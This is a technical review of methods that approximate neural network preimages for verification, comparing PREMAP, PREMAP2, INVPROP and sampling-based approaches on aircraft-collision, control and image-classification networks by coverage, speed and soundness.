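A quantitative property requires at least a share $p$ of the input range to give a desired output. To check it, *PREMAP* under-approximates the set of inputs that give that output, called the preimage, with polytopes. It returns "true" as soon as the polytopes fill the required share of the input range, and "false" if they still fall short after it has split every undecided neuron. At that stage the bounds are exact, so the polytopes fill the whole preimage. The procedure is therefore sound and complete if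 it splits on neurons, runs without an iteration limit and computes the polytopes' volumes exactly.

For the two-neuron network, the algorithm certifies the area outside the over-approximation as safe. This area grows from 0 to 33% of the square after the first cut and to 68.75%, the true safe area, after the second. The algorithm therefore can't confirm a requirement that at least 65% of the square be safe, or reject a requirement of 70%, until it makes the second cut.

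Splitting the input set by halving input ranges is sound, but if a box straddles the boundary where a neuron switches between inactive and active, that neuron stays undecided however small the box is. Splitting on whether the neuron is active avoids this, but in the worst case the algorithm has to process as many regions as an exact method would.

In one test, a network was supposed to advise "clear of conflict" on at least 90% of the inputs where two aircraft were moving apart vertically. *PREMAP* took 5.6 seconds to confirm that it did. A similar check for a simulated moon lander took 429 seconds.

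### Vertical collision avoidance

The main comparison with exact preimages uses the nine VerticalCAS networks, each with 21 hidden neurons. The task is to find the inputs for which each network advises "clear of conflict". The figures are averages.

| Method | Polytopes | Volume relative to the true set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact preimage | 131 | 100% | 6,363 s |
| *PREMAP*, under-approximation | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
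| *PREMAP*, over-approximation | 1 | 104.1% | 1.0 s |

The under-approximation was about 590 times as fast and used about a ninth as many polytopes. Its coverage was estimated from random samples, but the claim that the polytopes contain no wrong inputs rests on the linear bounds.

The speed-up may not hold against other exact methods, because the exact program in this comparison appears to have tried every conceivable activation pattern. On a parking task, it took 3,175 seconds for a network with 20 neurons, almost exactly half the time it needed for 21. That is about 3 milliseconds per pattern in both cases, counting $2^{20}$ and $2^{21}$ patterns. With one input fixed, the VerticalCAS networks have three free inputs, so at most 1,562 of the roughly two million patterns can occur. A forward algorithm that follows only the patterns that can occur would probably have been much faster, but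 the comparison doesn't include one.

### Larger controllers and images

*PREMAP* also handled controllers that were too large for that exact method. With a target of 75% coverage, it needed 66 polytopes and 31 seconds for a network with 128 hidden neurons that balances a pole on a cart. The moon lander's controller, also with 128 hidden neurons, needed 97 polytopes and 76 seconds. A network of 512 hidden neurons that steers one aircraft into formation with another needed 677 polytopes and almost ten minutes.

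For images, the method has to cut on neurons, because halving the ranges of hundreds of pixels would create too many boxes. The test network recognized handwritten digits from 784 pixels and had six layers of 100 neurons. When every pixel could change by up to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, 40 polytopes covered about 76% of the correctly classified images in 29 seconds. At 0.09, covering 75% took 563 polytopes and six minutes. When the pixels in a central 4-by-4 patch could take any value, 678 polytopes covered only 43%.

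Even if an approximation covers most of the set's volume, an engineer can learn little from it about small changes to an image. With 784 inputs, increasing the permitted change from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume by about $(7/6)^{784}$, or $10^{52}$. Almost all the volume lies near the outer limits of the permitted change, so an approximation could cover 75% of the larger set and still miss every image in the smaller one.

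*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, an improved version of the method. It chooses which neurons to split on by how much each one loosens the bounds, and draws new samples when a part of the input set has too few. PREMAP2 under-approximated the VerticalCAS preimages in 0.8 seconds, compared with 3.9 for the older version on the same machine, and raised coverage from 90.5% to 96.4%.

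The new version can also analyze convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and have many more neurons to consider. In tests on traffic signs, a small patch could take any colours, and each run had ten minutes to cover 90% of the images that the network still classified as intended. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded:

| Network | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 900 hidden neurons | 50% | 85% |
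| Convolutional | 36% | 70% |

Many of these problems were easy and needed no cuts. PREMAP2 completed 79% and 68% of the harder ones. However, neuron cuts are not always better. On the aircraft-formation task, PREMAP2 reached only 46.5% coverage in ten minutes with neuron cuts. The original PREMAP halved input ranges instead and reached its 75% target in about three minutes, though on different hardware.

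PREMAP2 also reports confidence intervals for its volume estimates. With 2,000 samples per part, most intervals were less than one percentage point wide. Users can weight the samples by how likely each input is, which brings the estimate closer to a failure probability.

### Using the unsafe outputs to tighten the bounds

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, introduced inverse bound propagation, or INVPROP, for over-approximations. The method picks a direction $c$ and looks for a lower limit on

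$$c \cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in I, \;\; f(x) \in U.$$

If the limit is $b$, every unsafe input satisfies $c \cdot x \ge b$. Repeating this for several directions $c$ gives a convex polytope that contains the whole unsafe set.

Solving the problem exactly requires a mixed-integer program. Kotha and colleagues replace each neuron whose input could be positive or negative with linear bounds, which leaves a linear program, and work with its dual. Any feasible values of the dual variables give a valid bound, so their method can improve these values by gradient ascent on a GPU and stop at any step.

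Ordinary bound propagation calculates each neuron's range from the inputs and the layers before it. INVPROP also uses the condition that the output is unsafe. This narrows the neurons' ranges, which tightens the straight lines, and the tighter lines narrow the ranges again. Suppose outputs of $1\tfrac12$ or more are unsafe in the two-neuron example, and we want the smallest unsafe $x_1$. The bound $y \le x_1 + 2$ gives $x_1 \ge -0.5$. Both neurons' sums are then at least $-1.5$ instead of $-2$, and the tighter lines give $x_1 \ge -0.19$. The next round raises the lower bound to about 0.01, and further rounds approach $\tfrac13$. The true minimum is $\tfrac12$, and splitting can close the rest of the gap. With the original threshold of 1, the lower bound stays at $-1$ however many rounds are run, so splitting is necessary from the start.

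A single convex polytope can't match the shape of every unsafe set, such as the bracket in the two-neuron example. INVPROP can avoid this limit by dividing the input set and approximating each part separately.

Kotha and colleagues traced a simple moving system back from an obstacle and obtained over-approximations 2,500 times as tight as those of earlier work, in less than half the time. Their over-approximations for a model of a quadrotor drone with six state variables were 257 times as tight. The verifier α,β-CROWN now includes their method.

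*PREMAP* was faster than an updated version of INVPROP on all three larger controllers and tighter on two of them. It took between 6 and 50 seconds, and its over-approximations were 23% to 25% larger than the true sets. INVPROP took between 225 and 361 seconds, and its sets were 12%, 38% and 88% too large. On the two-input parking task, INVPROP was slightly faster and tighter. The paper suggests combining INVPROP's tighter neuron ranges with PREMAP's choice of splits.

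### Boxes with a stated confidence

Sampling methods are faster still, but they allow some errors. Marzari and colleagues introduced ε-ProVe to list safe regions. It draws $n$ random inputs from a box. If all are safe or all are unsafe, it labels the box accordingly; otherwise it halves the box and repeats. The same procedure also lists unsafe regions.

If less than a share $R$ of a box is safe, the chance that all $n$ samples are safe is below $R^n$. For up to $m$ boxes to meet the standard together with confidence $\alpha$, the method needs

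$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - \alpha^{1/m})}{\ln R}.$$

With $R = 99.5\%$, a confidence of 99.9% and 10,000 boxes, the formula requires about 3,200 samples per box. It doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network.

For ACAS Xu network 2,1 and property 2, the method returned 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds, covering 97.47% of the input range. Based on a million random samples, an estimated 99.25% of the range was safe and about 0.75% was unsafe. Under the method's guarantee, up to 0.5% of each "safe" box may be unsafe, or about 0.49% of the range in total. Almost two thirds of all the unsafe inputs could therefore lie inside boxes labelled safe.

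Marzari and colleagues also prove a minimum coverage, but it is of little use with five inputs. The proof requires $R > 1 - \varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest side of a box that the program examines. It also requires the safe regions to be made of boxes at least $3\varepsilon$ wide. With $R = 99.5\%$ and $d = 5$, $\varepsilon$ must be more than 0.34, so a box $3\varepsilon$ wide would not fit in the input range. With two inputs, $\varepsilon$ can be as small as about 0.07, which makes the result informative.

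A newer method, RF-ProVe, produces fewer boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, train many small decision trees on 20,000 inputs, each of which divides the input range into boxes. They keep boxes that appear to contain only desired inputs and test most of them with about 1,380 fresh samples each. One wrong sample is enough to reject a box. The table shows their results for VerticalCAS and the formation task, each with a 90% coverage target:

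| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Wrong inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VerticalCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VerticalCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Formation flight | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Formation flight | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Formation flight | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

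Without the fresh samples, the error on formation flight was 3.4%, so this check does most of the work of keeping wrong inputs out.

The stated confidence of 99.9% applies to each box separately. If each of 136 boxes has a 0.1% chance of not meeting its guarantee, the chance that at least one doesn't can be around 13%. ε-ProVe's correction for many boxes would solve this but would require more samples. The errors Marzari and colleagues measured were below their limit of 0.5%.

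### When the exact set is worth computing

When a network has few inputs, exact computation can be fast enough that an approximation saves little time. For example, the face-lattice method computed the 104-piece unsafe set of ACAS Xu network 1,2 in about a minute and a half. None of the comparisons above tests an approximation against such a forward algorithm on the same network.

Thin failure regions are another reason to prefer the exact set, because random samples can easily miss them. If none of the samples guiding an under-approximation is unsafe, the result may stay empty, because the program has no evidence of unsafe inputs left to cover. PREMAP2 discards parts of the input set where no sample falls in the set it is under-approximating. An empty result is still a valid under-approximation, but it contains no unsafe inputs that an engineer could use to repair the network.

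High estimated coverage also doesn't prove that coverage is complete. In one digit-recognition problem, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while *PREMAP* took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that appeared to cover the entire input set. *PREMAP* estimated this coverage from samples, so a few misclassified images could remain outside the polytopes. Ruling them out would require a proof that the polytopes cover the entire input set, or an empty over-approximation of the misclassified images.

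A designer who needs exact preimages could also choose a different kind of model. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) describes one whose preimages are finite unions of ellipsoidal regions by construction. That model is not a ReLU network, so it doesn't help with an existing controller.
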